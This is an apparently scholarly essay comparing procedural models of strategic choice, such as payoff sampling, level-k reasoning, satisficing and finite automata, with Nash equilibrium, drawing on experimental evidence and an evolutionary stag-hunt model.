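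But payoff sampling predicts the wrong direction for both changes. In game 7, an opponent who plays right while Rowena is trying down gives her 14, which makes down look better than before. She now chooses up only if at least eleven of her twelve opponents play left, and even then the result may be a tie. The model therefore predicts that Rowena plays up less often and that Colin, who does well with left against down, plays left more often. The students instead played up more and left less. Impulse balance correctly predicts the rise in up but wrongly predicts a rise in left.

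The bonuses may have encouraged some cooperation, which none of the five theories allows for. Rowena gives Colin his bonus by playing up, and he gives Rowena hers by playing right. Both actions became more common. In an earlier pilot game, many of Selten and Chmura's participants said they had tried to cooperate.

Payoff sampling does better with games 2 and 8, another pair of twins. The share playing up rose from 0.217 to 0.250, and the share playing left rose from 0.527 to 0.586. With K = 6, payoff sampling predicts a rise from 0.185 to 0.222 for up and from 0.569 to 0.601 for left, which is correct in direction and roughly correct in size for both. People seem to respond to bonuses they cannot control, but sampling explains the response only in some games.

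Game 7 also poses a deeper problem for quantal response. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok argued in 2008 that the theory cannot be proved wrong, because a suitable choice of errors will make it fit any behaviour in any game. Goeree and colleagues answer that this is true only if the errors can differ systematically between actions. Under the usual assumption that errors are independent and identically distributed across actions, the theory predicts that a player will choose the better of two actions more than half the time.

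Average behaviour in game 7 breaks this rule. Given how often row players chose up, right paid column players an average of 9.97 per round and left paid 9.42, yet they chose left 56% of the time. No value of λ can produce that. Loss aversion could explain it, because left guarantees the column player 9 while right may pay only 8. If we put the actual frequency of up into the column player's balance condition, impulse balance predicts left 55% of the time.

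### How many samples do people take?

The corrected results give K = 6, but estimates vary across experiments. Brunner and his coauthors fitted the theories to several sets of data, with and without loss aversion. Their estimates ranged from 1 to 6 for payoff sampling, from 1 to 12 for action sampling, and from 0 to 3.62 for λ. An estimate of 0 for λ means that quantal response fits best when it assumes people choose at random.

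Some of the variation in λ is harmless because its value depends on the units of payoff. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect on behaviour as multiplying λ by ten. The sample size in a sampling model is a number of trials, so payoff units can't explain why it varies. Selten and colleagues blamed the variation on the small datasets in the other experiments, one of which had only eight independent groups compared with their 108. They also doubted that estimates from a few very similar games could apply to a wider class.

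The predictions of sampling models depend on K, which weakens the case for sampling as a predictive theory. In game 1, the predicted share playing up is 38% with K = 1 and 7% with K = 6. A theorist who does not know K in advance can predict little about Rowena except that she will choose up less than half the time. Selten and Chmura tried to limit the problem by requiring one value of K, and one value of λ, to fit all twelve games. Each game has only two numbers to predict, so choosing a new parameter for each game would, in their words, do "half the job".

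Selten and colleagues suggested estimating the parameters from something other than the choices, such as the structure of the game or the player's memory. If people with better memories behaved as if they had a larger K, that would support the theory more than another good fit would. Until someone can estimate the parameters this way, impulse balance has an advantage, since it does as well as the sampling theories in these games and has no parameter to adjust. Brunner and his coauthors saw this as a drawback for empirical work, because the theory cannot adapt to different data, but it is surely a strength in a theory meant to predict behaviour in new games.

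### Do people actually sample?

Four theories with different accounts of how people choose fit the data about equally well. They cannot all be right, so matching the average frequencies is not good evidence for any particular procedure. Selten and Chmura found it hard to explain why such different principles led to such similar predictions, and wanted games in which the predictions would differ more.

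The experiment's conditions also did not suit payoff sampling very well. As in the centipede experiment, the students knew the payoffs, and after each round they could work out what the other action would have paid without trying it.

Chmura and colleagues looked for the procedures more directly by turning the theories into learning models. In their version of payoff sampling, a player randomly draws K past rounds in which she chose up and K in which she chose down, then plays the action with the higher total payoff. For each game, they ran 500 simulations of a group of eight such players over 200 rounds and compared the results with the students' behaviour.

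The simulated payoff samplers predicted play worse than Nash equilibrium did. Even with K = 2, which fitted best, their average squared distance was 0.047, compared with 0.005 for simulated action samplers. This may be because a player who draws on her own past learns about an action only while she is using it. If up goes badly in the early rounds, she plays it less and gets few new results that might change her mind. This cannot happen in the equilibrium theory, where every player gets fresh trials of both actions.

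Chmura and colleagues also used each student's own history to predict what that student would do next. Payoff sampling, now with a best K of 1, predicted individual choices less accurately than tossing a coin or assuming that students would repeat their last choice, which they did 74% of the time. Action sampling beat both benchmarks but did worse than always predicting the average frequencies for the game. The most accurate model learns from the payoffs of both the chosen and the rejected action, and gives more weight to recent rounds when opponents' behaviour seems to be changing.

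This is the strongest evidence in these experiments against treating payoff sampling as a literal description. It does not rule out every version, since the students might have sampled mainly from recent rounds, or sampled only occasionally and repeated their choice in between. But defending the claim that people sample requires a version that can predict individual choices, and the equilibrium theory does not predict the order of those choices.

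### Tests in other settings

Noti used the Bonn data to ask whether an economist can work out one missing payoff in a game if she knows all the other payoffs and how people played. Economists face this problem when they study auctions, for example, where they can see the bids but not what the goods are worth to the bidders.

Suppose that Rowena's payoff of 10 for up against left in game 1 is unknown. An economist who assumes Nash equilibrium will choose the number x that makes Rowena indifferent when Colin plays left 69% of the time:

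0.69x = 0.69 × 9 + 0.31 × 10, which gives x ≈ 13.5.

Someone who assumes quantal response will infer from how seldom Rowena plays up that its payoff must be clearly lower than that of down. With λ = 1.05, the estimate is 10.1, almost exactly the correct value of 10. In game 7, where the correct value is also 10, the two estimates are 16.7 and 13.7.

Noti repeated this exercise for the payoffs in all twelve games, and the two sampling theories, quantal response, and impulse balance all gave more accurate estimates than Nash equilibrium. A fifth method, which assumes only that people tend to choose actions they will regret less over the whole session, gave fewer close estimates than these four but also fewer large errors, and its mean squared error was lower. The comparison slightly favours the theories with a parameter, because the values of K and λ were estimated from the same twelve games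 using all the payoffs.

In many economic situations, people have more than two actions or face more than one opponent at a time. Goerg and Selten (2009) studied cyclic duopoly games, and Chmura and colleagues report that impulse balance again predicted behaviour better than Nash equilibrium. This shows that the failure of Nash equilibrium is not limited to games with two actions, but it provides little evidence about sampling.

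Common-pool resources, such as a shared fishing ground, provide a more relevant test. The more each person takes, the less everyone else gets for their effort. In 2015, Cárdenas, Mantilla and Sethi compared the predictions of payoff sampling with the results of earlier experiments on such games. They used one trial per action, which left no parameter to fit. The model reproduced the wide spread of choices and the continued use of strictly dominated actions, neither of which Nash equilibrium can explain. Quantal response matched the data about as well with a separate λ for each game, but less well with a single λ for all of them.

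This is better evidence for the one-trial model than anything in the Bonn experiment. When there are many possible actions and several opponents, people have difficulty working out what a different choice would have earned, so they may have more reason to rely on what they have tried. They would also find it harder to repeat each action six times.

*Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* lists public goods as another application of payoff sampling, studied by Mantilla, Sethi and Cárdenas. Sampling and altruism can both explain why people contribute, but they make different predictions about how contributions depend on r, the number of dollars each group member receives for every dollar contributed.

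Suppose each member of a group of three can keep a dollar or contribute it, each contributed dollar pays every member r dollars, and each person tries both options once. If r is between 0.5 and 1, the equilibrium condition is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma with two trials, and 28% of people contribute. If r is below 0.5, a person will contribute only if both other members contribute when she tries contributing and neither does when she tries keeping her dollar. This happens too rarely to sustain any contributions.

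The model therefore predicts the same 28% contribution rate whether each dollar contributed returns 55 cents or 95 cents to each person, but no contributions at 45 cents. Altruism or noisy choice would more naturally make contributions rise gradually with the return. An experiment that varied the return in small steps around 50 cents could distinguish these explanations, particularly if participants had to discover their payoffs by trying each option.

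## What other decision procedures have been used to model players?

Osborne and Rubinstein also gave a general definition of equilibrium that covers many procedures for choosing an action besides sampling. Some rival models do not fit this definition, including those economists most often use for people playing a game for the first time.

### Rules for choosing among lotteries

Once we know how opponents play, each of a player's actions is a lottery over payoffs. If 62% of drivers take the wide road, then taking it pays 2 with probability 0.62 and 4 with probability 0.38. A choice rule C takes the list of lotteries, one for each action, and gives the probability that the player picks each one. Osborne and Rubinstein call a distribution of play α a C-procedural equilibrium if

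C(a, α) = α(a) for every action a,

where C(a, α) is the probability that the rule picks a when opponents play according to α. The S(1)-equilibrium comes from the rule "draw once from each lottery and take the highest".

Robert Rosenthal proposed another rule in 1989, in which the gap between the probabilities of two actions is θ times the gap between their expected payoffs. In the game of the two roads, this means

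p − (1 − p) = θ[(4 − 2p) − (1 + 2p)], which gives p = (1 + 3θ)/(2 + 4θ).

Players choose at random when θ is 0. The share on the wide road is 0.67 when θ is 1, and it approaches the Nash value of 0.75 as θ grows.

In 1997, Chen, Friedman and Thisse used ratios instead. In the simplest version of their rule, a player who expects twice as much from one action as from another chooses it twice as often. This puts 4/7 of drivers, or 57%, on the wide road.

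Adding the same constant to every payoff can change the ratio rule's predictions. Rubinstein applies the rule to a prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects. In one equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability 1/4. If we add 1 to every payoff, this probability rises to 0.39. Adding a constant to von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities should not affect behaviour, so the payoffs in this model must measure something else.

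No choice rule reproduces Nash equilibrium in every game. Osborne and Rubinstein's proof uses the two games mentioned earlier, in which a player gets 1 unless both players choose b (in the first game) or a (in the second). In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, both players choose a in the first game and b in the second. But either action yields 1 for certain in both equilibria, so the list of lotteries is the same. A choice rule gives the same choice for identical lists, so it cannot give a in one game and b in the other.

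Action sampling does not fit the definition either. When each driver observes one other driver and best-responds, half of them take each road, so a pays 2 or 4 with equal probability, and b pays 3 or 1. Suppose b's payoffs are swapped, so that it pays 1 against a and 3 against b. If opponents still split equally, the lotteries are unchanged, so a choice rule that uses only the lotteries and gave an even split before would give one again. But a is now better against either opponent, so every action sampler plays it. Action sampling depends on which action does better against the same opponent, and the lotteries don't include that information.

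### Reasoning a few steps ahead

In an equilibrium, players respond to how others actually behave. A driver on her first morning in town has had no chance to learn this, and level-k models describe how she might reason about what other drivers will do.

*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) gives a standard version of the level-k model. Level-0 players pick each action with equal probability. Level-1 players best-respond to level 0, level-2 players to level 1, and so on, so k is the number of steps of reasoning, not the number of samples.

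In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong introduced in 2004, each player believes the others are a mixture of all the levels below her own, in their true proportions, and best-responds to that mixture. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, so the average level τ alone fixes the share of players at each level. Camerer and his coauthors recommended a τ of 1.5.

The table applies both models to the guessing game in which the target is two-thirds of the average.

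| Level | Share of players if τ = 1.5 | Guess, level-k | Guess, cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | random, average 50 | random, average 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |

In the level-k model, each level's guess is two-thirds of the guess one level below. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, because those levels make up 22% and 33% of the population. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that. A level-3 player expects an average of 35.9.

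Level-k guesses approach zero as k rises, but cognitive hierarchy guesses level off at about 22. This is because a player at a very high level has nearly correct beliefs about the others, so she guesses two-thirds of 33.5, the average guess across the whole population. That average is fairly close to the 36.7 that Camerer reported for German students.

In the game of the two roads, a level-1 player expects 3 from the wide road and 2 from the narrow one, so she takes the wide road. A level-2 player expects to meet her there and takes the narrow road, and a level-3 player takes the wide road. The cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5 predicts that 64% of drivers take the wide road.

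### A procedure or a mistaken belief?

In level-k models, every player above level 0 maximises expected payoff. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, call players "strategic" if they form explicit beliefs about what others will do, as players above level 0 do. Savage's axioms allow any belief, so someone who expects random guesses and picks 33 is VNM-rational. On this reading, the level-k model keeps expected-utility maximisation and drops only the assumption that beliefs are correct.

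The model does, however, specify how players form their beliefs, which the standard model does not. A level-1 player may not need a belief, because she can add up her payoffs in each row of the table, 2 + 4 for the wide road and 3 + 1 for the narrow one, and pick the row with the higher total. This gives the same choice as best-responding to an opponent who chooses at random. An experimenter could distinguish the two procedures by telling her that 90% of drivers take the wide road. She would switch to the narrow road if she were best-responding to a belief, but not if she were adding up payoffs.

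Samplers also optimise in a sense. Osborne and Rubinstein say that their player does the best she can given her beliefs, and that only her way of linking actions to consequences is boundedly rational. Unlike a sampler, a level-k player applies a single view of her opponent to all her actions. Above level 0, she therefore never plays a strictly dominated action and ignores any bonus she cannot affect. A sampler may play a dominated action, and such a bonus may change her choice. Level-k is best seen as a procedure for forming beliefs joined to the standard model of choice, which makes it a smaller departure from VNM rationality than payoff sampling.

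### Aspirations in repeated games

A player who satisfices, in Simon's sense, needs no beliefs about the opponent. In a repeated game, a simple version of the rule is to repeat the last action if it paid at least the player's aspiration level and otherwise switch. Suppose two players with an aspiration level of 1.5 follow this rule in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

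| This round | Payoffs | Next round |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | Both cooperate |
| One cooperates, one defects | 0 and 4 | Both defect |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | Both cooperate |

They reach mutual cooperation within two rounds from any starting point and stay there. Neither has to know the other's payoffs, or even that there is another player.

The result depends on the aspiration level. If both players aim for only 0.5, they are content with mutual defection and never leave it. If both aim for 3.5, mutual cooperation disappoints them too, so they alternate between it and mutual defection.

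Simon thought that aspirations adjust to experience, and this can help players cooperate. Suppose both players start by cooperating with an aspiration of 3.5, which moves halfway towards the latest payoff after each round. They defect in the second round, but by the third their aspirations have fallen to about 2.1, and they cooperate from then on. Adjustment does not help players who start by defecting with an aspiration of 0.5, because their aspirations never rise above the payoff of 1 they already get.

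Satisficers are also easy to exploit. Against someone who always defects, a player with a fixed aspiration of 1.5 switches every round. She averages 0.5 and her opponent averages 2.5, although she could get 1 by always defecting.

### Strategies as machines

A strategy in a repeated game specifies an action after every possible history, so it can be extremely complicated. In a 1986 paper, and in a 1988 paper with Dilip Abreu, Rubinstein assumed that players prefer simple strategies. He described each strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the opponent's action determines the next state. The complexity of a machine is its number of states.

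Rubinstein explains the model with the same prisoner's dilemma. Players care first about their long-run average payoff, and use complexity only to choose between machines that earn the same. Without the concern for complexity, players can sustain in equilibrium any pattern of play that gives each of them an average of at least 1, because they can threaten to defect forever after a deviation.

That threat requires a machine with two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. If both players use this machine, they always cooperate and never reach the punishing state. Each player can therefore remove that state to get a smaller machine, but this also removes the threat. A threat can survive in equilibrium only if the machines use the state that carries it out.

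In one equilibrium that meets this condition, both machines begin in a state called "showoff", in which they defect. A machine leaves this state only when its opponent defects, and it then cooperates until its opponent defects again. The players defect once, which shows that they can punish, and then cooperate from then on, for an average payoff of 3 each. If one of them always defected, her payoff would alternate between 1 and 4 and average 2.5.

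This machine makes the same moves as a satisficer with an aspiration of 1.5 who starts by defecting. But the satisficer reacts only to her last payoff, while the machine's owner chose it after analysing the whole game, so changing the payoffs can make them behave differently. If mutual defection paid 1.8 instead of 1, two such satisficers would be satisfied and keep defecting. Two of the machines would still be in equilibrium, because always defecting against one of them would earn an average of only 2.9.

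Saving on states also rules out many patterns of play. Rubinstein compares two paratroopers, one of whom must jump after counting to 100 and the other after counting to 101. The second doesn't need to count, because he can watch the first and jump after him. Similarly, a player whose machine keeps track of time only to know when to change her action can often save states by watching her opponent. In equilibrium, if one player takes the same action in two rounds, so does the other. Play in the prisoner's dilemma can therefore mix mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or the players can take turns defecting while the other cooperates, but no equilibrium combines the two patterns.

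These results depend on how the theorist measures complexity and when players can simplify. Rubinstein describes a 1990 result by Banks and Sundaram, who also counted the links between states and found that only permanent defection survives in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation also disappears if players can discard states they will never use again, since the showoff state is needed only in the first round.

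Complexity can also help cooperation. Suppose two players each choose to stop or continue in each of T rounds. In each round, both get 3 if they both continue and 1 if they both stop. If only one stops, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. As in the centipede game, the only Nash outcome is to stop at once. But a player who plans to stop only in the last round has to count to T, which takes T states, while always continuing takes one. Stopping in the last round gains her only 2, so if each extra state lowers a player's payoff by at least 2/(T − 1), it is an equilibrium for both players to continue to the end. With 101 rounds, that threshold is 0.02 per state.

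In these models, the player chooses a simple machine by comparing the payoff and complexity of every possible machine. Rubinstein admits that this is in some sense harder than finding an optimal strategy in the ordinary game. He does not think this is strange, because people often put a lot of thought into instructions for subordinates with limited abilities. That explanation is sensible for a company writing rules for its staff, but less convincing for a single player, who would need the abilities that the model is supposed to avoid assuming.

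### Predicting the first play of an unfamiliar game

Level-k models have been tested most on games that people play once, without feedback. Wright and Leyton-Brown combined ten datasets, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They fitted each model on some of the games and scored it by the probability it assigned to people's choices in the others. A flexible model therefore can't score well just by learning the peculiarities of the games used to fit it.

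In 82% of the games, someone chose an action that has zero probability in every Nash equilibrium. To include Nash equilibrium in the comparison, Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore had to assume that players sometimes choose at random, and they estimated how often. Even with this adjustment, Nash equilibrium predicted worse than all five behavioural models on most of the datasets.

Quantal response equilibrium predicted better than level-k and cognitive hierarchy on some datasets and worse on others. Quantal level-k, which Stahl and Wilson proposed in 1994, predicted best of the existing models on the combined data. Its players reason at most two steps ahead and are more likely to make mistakes that reduce their payoffs slightly than mistakes that reduce them a lot. Limited reasoning and noisy choice therefore seem to be separate features of how people play.

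The estimates give less support to the idea that people reason in steps. For the cognitive hierarchy model, Wright and Leyton-Brown estimate an average level between 0.51 and 0.59, far below the recommended 1.5. This would mean that 55% to 60% of players choose completely at random. It seems more likely that the model assigns players to level 0 when it cannot explain their behaviour. In a later paper, they therefore look for better descriptions of level 0, using rules that can be applied to the payoff table of any game.

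In a larger study, *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues tested how much such models miss. They collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in 2,416 two-action games. Each person played 20 games against different opponents and learned no results until the end. The researchers also trained a neural network to predict the choices directly from the payoffs, as Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang had done with other machine-learning methods in 2019. They then scored each theory's accuracy on a scale where random guessing is 0% and the network's accuracy is 100%.

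| Model | Share of the network's improvement over guessing |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level-1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level-2, with noise that varies between games | 96% |
| Level of reasoning and noise both vary between games | 97% |

One step of reasoning explains much of how people play. Letting the amount of noise differ between games closes most of the remaining gap between predicted and observed play, even if the model assumes everyone reasons exactly two steps ahead. People respond well to their beliefs in some games and poorly in others.

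To find out why, Zhu and colleagues built a complexity index from features of the payoff table, such as how many steps of reasoning lead to equilibrium and how hard it is to weigh one action's advantages against another's. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer over games that scored higher on the index and were less sure of their choices, though both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

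This supports Simon's view that the difficulty of a problem affects what people do. But the model represents difficulty as noise and doesn't specify what people do differently when a game is hard, which a procedural theory might explain. The study also left out games without a pure Nash equilibrium, so it had none like those in the Bonn experiment.

Neither study tested sampling. Wright and Leyton-Brown excluded payoff sampling and action sampling because they regarded them as models of learning in repeated games. That description fits players who actually try each action, but Rubinstein prefers the interpretation in which players only imagine trying them, which they could do before their first move.

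### Are there too many procedures?

A theorist who gives up expected-utility maximisation has a great many alternatives. Rubinstein himself worried in 1998 that without the assumption of rationality, which perhaps serves more to impose a minimum of discipline on theorists than to describe people, "we are left with a strong sense of arbitrariness".

The same limitation can be modelled in different ways. Rubinstein gives the example of someone who looks only two days ahead. Each day she can take a payment or pass, and the payment grows daily. Taking it today does not stop her from taking it tomorrow. If she plans both days together, she takes the payment every day. If she treats tomorrow's choice as predictable but outside her control, there is an equilibrium in which she takes it only every second day. On the days she passes, she does so because she expects to take the next day's larger payment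 only if she passes. Rubinstein thinks neither version captures limited foresight properly.

In the later essay, Rubinstein answers the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that every model makes very special assumptions, because weak assumptions lead to no conclusions. Full rationality is also a special assumption, and it seems less arbitrary mainly because many people think it is how one ought to behave. He compares models to stories and asks whether a story about people who behave "according to the book" is more interesting than one about people who do not.

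The first part of this answer is sound, because rationality alone ruled out nothing in the game of the two roads and theorists had to add assumptions about beliefs to get a prediction. But the comparison with stories will satisfy only someone who shares Rubinstein's view that economic theory is not meant to predict. Simon, who did not share it, complained in a letter that Rubinstein printed at the end of his 1998 book that the models came from the armchair and that economists needed evidence about "what models are worth building and testing". Rubinstein replied that a procedure is worth studying if it sounds like a natural part of how people decide and leads to interesting conclusions. By that standard, satisficing would be worth studying even if nobody had shown that it was common.

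When the aim is prediction, testing models on new games provides some of the missing discipline, but the choice of games matters. In one of Wright and Leyton-Brown's datasets, half the games had been chosen because people played them much as Nash equilibrium predicts. Nash equilibrium could predict play in those games better than quantal level-k, but only when Wright and Leyton-Brown used whichever equilibrium best fitted the choices they were trying to predict. Its predictions were still poor when averaged over all the equilibria. A researcher can avoid hand-picked games by defining a large family of games in advance and drawing from it at random.

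In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) used AI agents to predict people's first choices in a family of 883,320 games, in which two players each pick a number and may earn a bonus that depends on both choices. The agents were copies of the language model GPT-4o with instructions to reason to various depths. Manning and Horton had set the mix of agents using fewer than 200 human choices from one earlier game. In 1,490 games played by 4,249 people, the agents gave the average human choice 1.54 times the probability that GPT-4o gave it without such instructions. The ratio was 1.48 against the cognitive hierarchy model, 1.38 against Nash equilibrium with some random play, and 1.22 against treating every number as equally likely. Agents told to "always pick" a certain number could match the choices in the earlier game perfectly, but they failed when the rules changed.

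These ratios imply that the cognitive hierarchy model, with its recommended τ of 1.5, predicted worse than treating every number as equally likely. Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimates suggest that a lower τ might have done better. But a theorist has to choose τ before applying the model to a new kind of game, just as she has to choose K in a sampling model.

Testing on new games also cannot separate procedures that predict the same behaviour in those games. In the game of the two roads, the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5 and payoff sampling with K = 2 both put 64% of drivers on the wide road, so observing even thousands of drivers would not show which model was right. Paying each driver a bonus of 10 when the other takes the narrow road would separate the models, because the cognitive hierarchy prediction would stay at 64% and the payoff sampling prediction would fall to 58%.

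## Can procedurally rational players outlast expected-utility maximisers?

Bairagya and Chakraborty model a population containing both samplers and VNM-rational players, in which the type that earns more becomes more common. They argue that in one kind of game, samplers who try each action once can keep VNM-rational newcomers out, even though samplers make mistakes that VNM-rational players avoid.

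### A stag hunt with different payoffs

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose to cooperate in hunting a stag, which takes both of them, or defect and catch a hare alone. Each hunter's payoff is 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 1 | s |
| She defects | t | 0 |

In the ordinary stag hunt, 1 > t ≥ 0 > s. A hunter who waits for a stag alone gets the worst result, while one who deserts her partner still gets a hare. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, so VNM rationality does not determine which one the hunters will reach.

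Bairagya and Chakraborty change the order to 1 > 0 > s > t, which makes deserting a partner worse than being deserted but keeps both equilibria. They argue that people are good at spotting cheats and care about their own reputations, so early hunters would have preferred being cheated to cheating.

Let x be the share of players who cooperate. A player who tries each action once gets 1 from cooperating if she meets a cooperator, and no other payoff is as high. This has probability x. If she meets a defector instead, she gets s, which beats defection only if she met a cooperator while defecting and got t. This has probability x(1 − x). She therefore chooses cooperation with probability

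x + x(1 − x) = 2x − x².

This is more than x whenever x is between 0 and 1. For example, if 10% of players cooperate, 19% of those revising their choice will adopt cooperation. Cooperation therefore spreads from any positive starting share, as giving did in the book exchange, because a newcomer has two chances of meeting someone who persuades her.

A VNM-rational player compares the expected payoff from cooperating, x + (1 − x)s, with that from defecting, xt, and cooperates if x is above −s/(1 − s − t). When s = −1 and t = −1.5, this threshold is about 0.29. Two such players may settle on mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on what they expect of each other at the start.

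### How the two types play each other

In the model, two players who meet work out what to do by repeatedly imagining each other's choices. Suppose Rowena's belief after m steps is that Colin will cooperate with probability xₘ, and his belief about her is yₘ. She works out how he would respond to yₘ and adds the answer to a running average:

xₘ₊₁ = [m xₘ + R(yₘ)]/(m + 1),

where R is 1 if he would cooperate and 0 if he would defect. Colin updates his belief about Rowena in the same way. If either of them is a sampler, her response comes from imagined trials, in which the belief about her opponent gives the odds of meeting a cooperator. The process continues until the beliefs settle, and the players then act as each expects the other to act.

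Suppose s = −1, t = −1.5 and each player initially believes the other will cooperate with probability 0.27. A VNM-rational player cooperates only if this belief is above 0.29. If Rowena and Colin are both VNM-rational, each therefore expects the other to defect, and both beliefs fall to zero. If Rowena is a sampler, a belief of 0.27 leads her to cooperate with probability 0.47. Colin knows this, so his estimate of the probability that she will cooperate soon passes 0.29 and he decides to cooperate. She foresees this, and they both end up hunting the stag.

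Since the result depends on where the beliefs start, Bairagya and Chakraborty average each type's payoff over all possible pairs of starting beliefs, which they treat as equally likely. They do this numerically for the whole range of payoffs. Applying their method to s = −1 and t = −1.5 gives these averages:

| | Against a sampler | Against a VNM-rational player |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler earns | 1.00 | 0.90 |
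| VNM-rational player earns | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Two samplers always reach mutual cooperation, unless both start out certain that the other will defect. A sampler and a VNM-rational player reach it from 90% of starting beliefs, and two VNM-rational players from 89%.

A type is an evolutionarily stable strategy if it earns more against itself than a mutant earns against it. If the two earn the same, it must earn more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself. Samplers are evolutionarily stable because they earn 1 against each other, while a VNM-rational mutant earns only 0.90 against them. VNM-rational players are not stable, since they earn 0.89 against each other and a sampler mutant earns 0.90 against them.

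Bairagya and Chakraborty find that samplers with K = 1 are stable for every s and t in the required order, while VNM-rational players are stable only in a small part of the range. In a finite population, a single VNM-rational mutant earns less than the samplers around it and is less likely to take over than a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage. Samplers also prevail when mutations keep occurring, and when the VNM-rational mutants form their beliefs at random instead of updating them.

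Players with K = 2 cooperate less reliably. If s = −1.5 and t = −2, one meeting with a cooperator is not enough to persuade them, and cooperation spreads only if at least 23% of players already cooperate. Samplers with K = 1 also resist players with K = 2, so the least careful samplers do best in this model.

### How much depends on the payoffs?

The result disappears in the ordinary stag hunt, where s is the lowest payoff. A sampler then chooses cooperation only if she meets a cooperator when she tries cooperating. This happens with probability x, so the share of cooperators stays constant, whatever its initial value.

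In some ordinary stag hunts, VNM-rational players do better than samplers. When s = −0.5 and t = 0.5, the VNM-rational players' threshold is 0.5. By symmetry, two of them reach mutual cooperation from half of all starting beliefs, so they average 0.5. A VNM-rational player paired with a sampler also averages 0.5. Two samplers settle on the average of their starting beliefs and often miscoordinate, so they average only about 0.29. VNM-rational mutants would therefore invade a population of samplers.

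The new payoffs also make cooperation easier for VNM-rational players. If s is −1, lowering t from 0.5 to −1.5 reduces their threshold from 0.67 to 0.29. The dislike of cheating would by itself have produced much of the cooperation that Bairagya and Chakraborty attribute to bounded rationality.

Their game also offers no opportunity to exploit a sampler, since both players in a mixed pair end up with the same payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, some samplers with K = 2 can keep cooperating, and a VNM-rational newcomer would always defect and earn more than the samplers' average.

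### What the players know

Colin cooperated in the example above because he knew Rowena was a sampler. The model requires players to know each other's types and methods of updating, as well as the payoffs. This is a lot to ask of players who are supposed to be boundedly rational. A sampler who can simulate her opponent's reasoning step by step is very unlike the newcomer who need not even know she is playing a game.

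The treatment of starting beliefs matters even more. A VNM-rational mutant does badly among cooperating samplers only because she sometimes starts out expecting defection. If she had watched them hunt first, she would expect cooperation, cooperate herself and earn 1 like everyone else. Bairagya and Chakraborty suggest that members of small hunter-gatherer groups could form beliefs by watching each other, but this would eliminate the samplers' advantage over a lone mutant.

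The calculations also use the response to the average belief about a sampler as an approximation for the average response to her. Beliefs about her vary because her imagined trials are random. The approximation can matter for a VNM-rational player, whose choice changes abruptly at the threshold of 0.29. If his belief is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, he will cooperate half the time, but the approximation uses the average of 0.3 and has him cooperate for certain. Bairagya and Chakraborty found by simulation that the approximation worked well for two samplers, but they did not check it for mixed pairs.

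Selten and Chmura's experiment is cited as evidence that real people sample, though other economists later corrected its ranking of the theories. The experiment fits K = 6, not K = 1. With s = −1 and t = −1.5, a player who meets one cooperator in six trials of cooperation gets a total of −4, compared with 0 from defecting against defectors. If she meets the cooperator while defecting, she gets −1.5, still better than the −6 from cooperating against six defectors. A few cooperators would therefore lead almost nobody to cooperate, and players like those in the experiment could remain stuck in mutual defection.

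### Does evolution favour sophistication?

Long before this model, economists had asked whether cleverer players drive out simpler ones. Stahl (1991), in *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, imagined a population of "dumb" players, who always take the same action, and several levels of smart players. First-level smart players know what the dumb players do, second-level players also know what the first level does, and so on. Each type's growth rate depends on its payoff.

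Actions that are not rationalizable die out, along with the dumb players who use them. But dumb players who happen to have the right action survive, because they earn as much as anyone who reasoned their way to it. As Stahl puts it, "being right is just as good as being smart". If play in the population settles down, no level of smartness has a lasting advantage. If there is a highest level of smartness, the smart players never drive out all the dumb ones. If maintaining each higher level also takes more from a player's payoff, the highest levels die out.

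Stahl's principle also applies to the stag hunt. A player who always cooperated, and whose opponents knew it, would earn 1 against both samplers and VNM-rational players. She would match a sampler's payoff among samplers and exceed it among VNM-rational players. Bairagya and Chakraborty leave such players out, so their model shows that sampling can beat one kind of reasoning, but not that evolution would produce sampling.

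Level-k players of different levels can also coexist. In the game of the two roads, level-1 players take the wide road and level-2 players take the narrow one. Each type does better when it is rare, and the two earn the same when three-quarters of players are at level 1. In *Evolution of theories of mind*, Mohlin (2012) found that lower levels survive alongside higher ones under plausible conditions. Mohlin also reported in a working paper (2009) that evolution does not in general lead to Nash play in unfamiliar games.

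A simple player may even benefit from being recognised as simple, as the sampler did when Colin knew her type. Heller's *Three steps ahead* (2015) examined this possibility in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players learn when the game will end only a certain number of rounds in advance. Each player has some chance of finding out how far ahead the other can see.

If the chance of recognising an opponent's foresight is neither too low nor too high, players who see one round ahead can coexist stably with players who see three. The short-sighted players cooperate in the second-to-last round, which loses them a point. But a far-sighted player who recognises a short-sighted opponent cooperates with her for one round longer than with another far-sighted player. Short sight would bring too little benefit to survive if players rarely recognised each other's foresight, while near-certain recognition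 would lead to an arms race to see further ahead and defect earlier.

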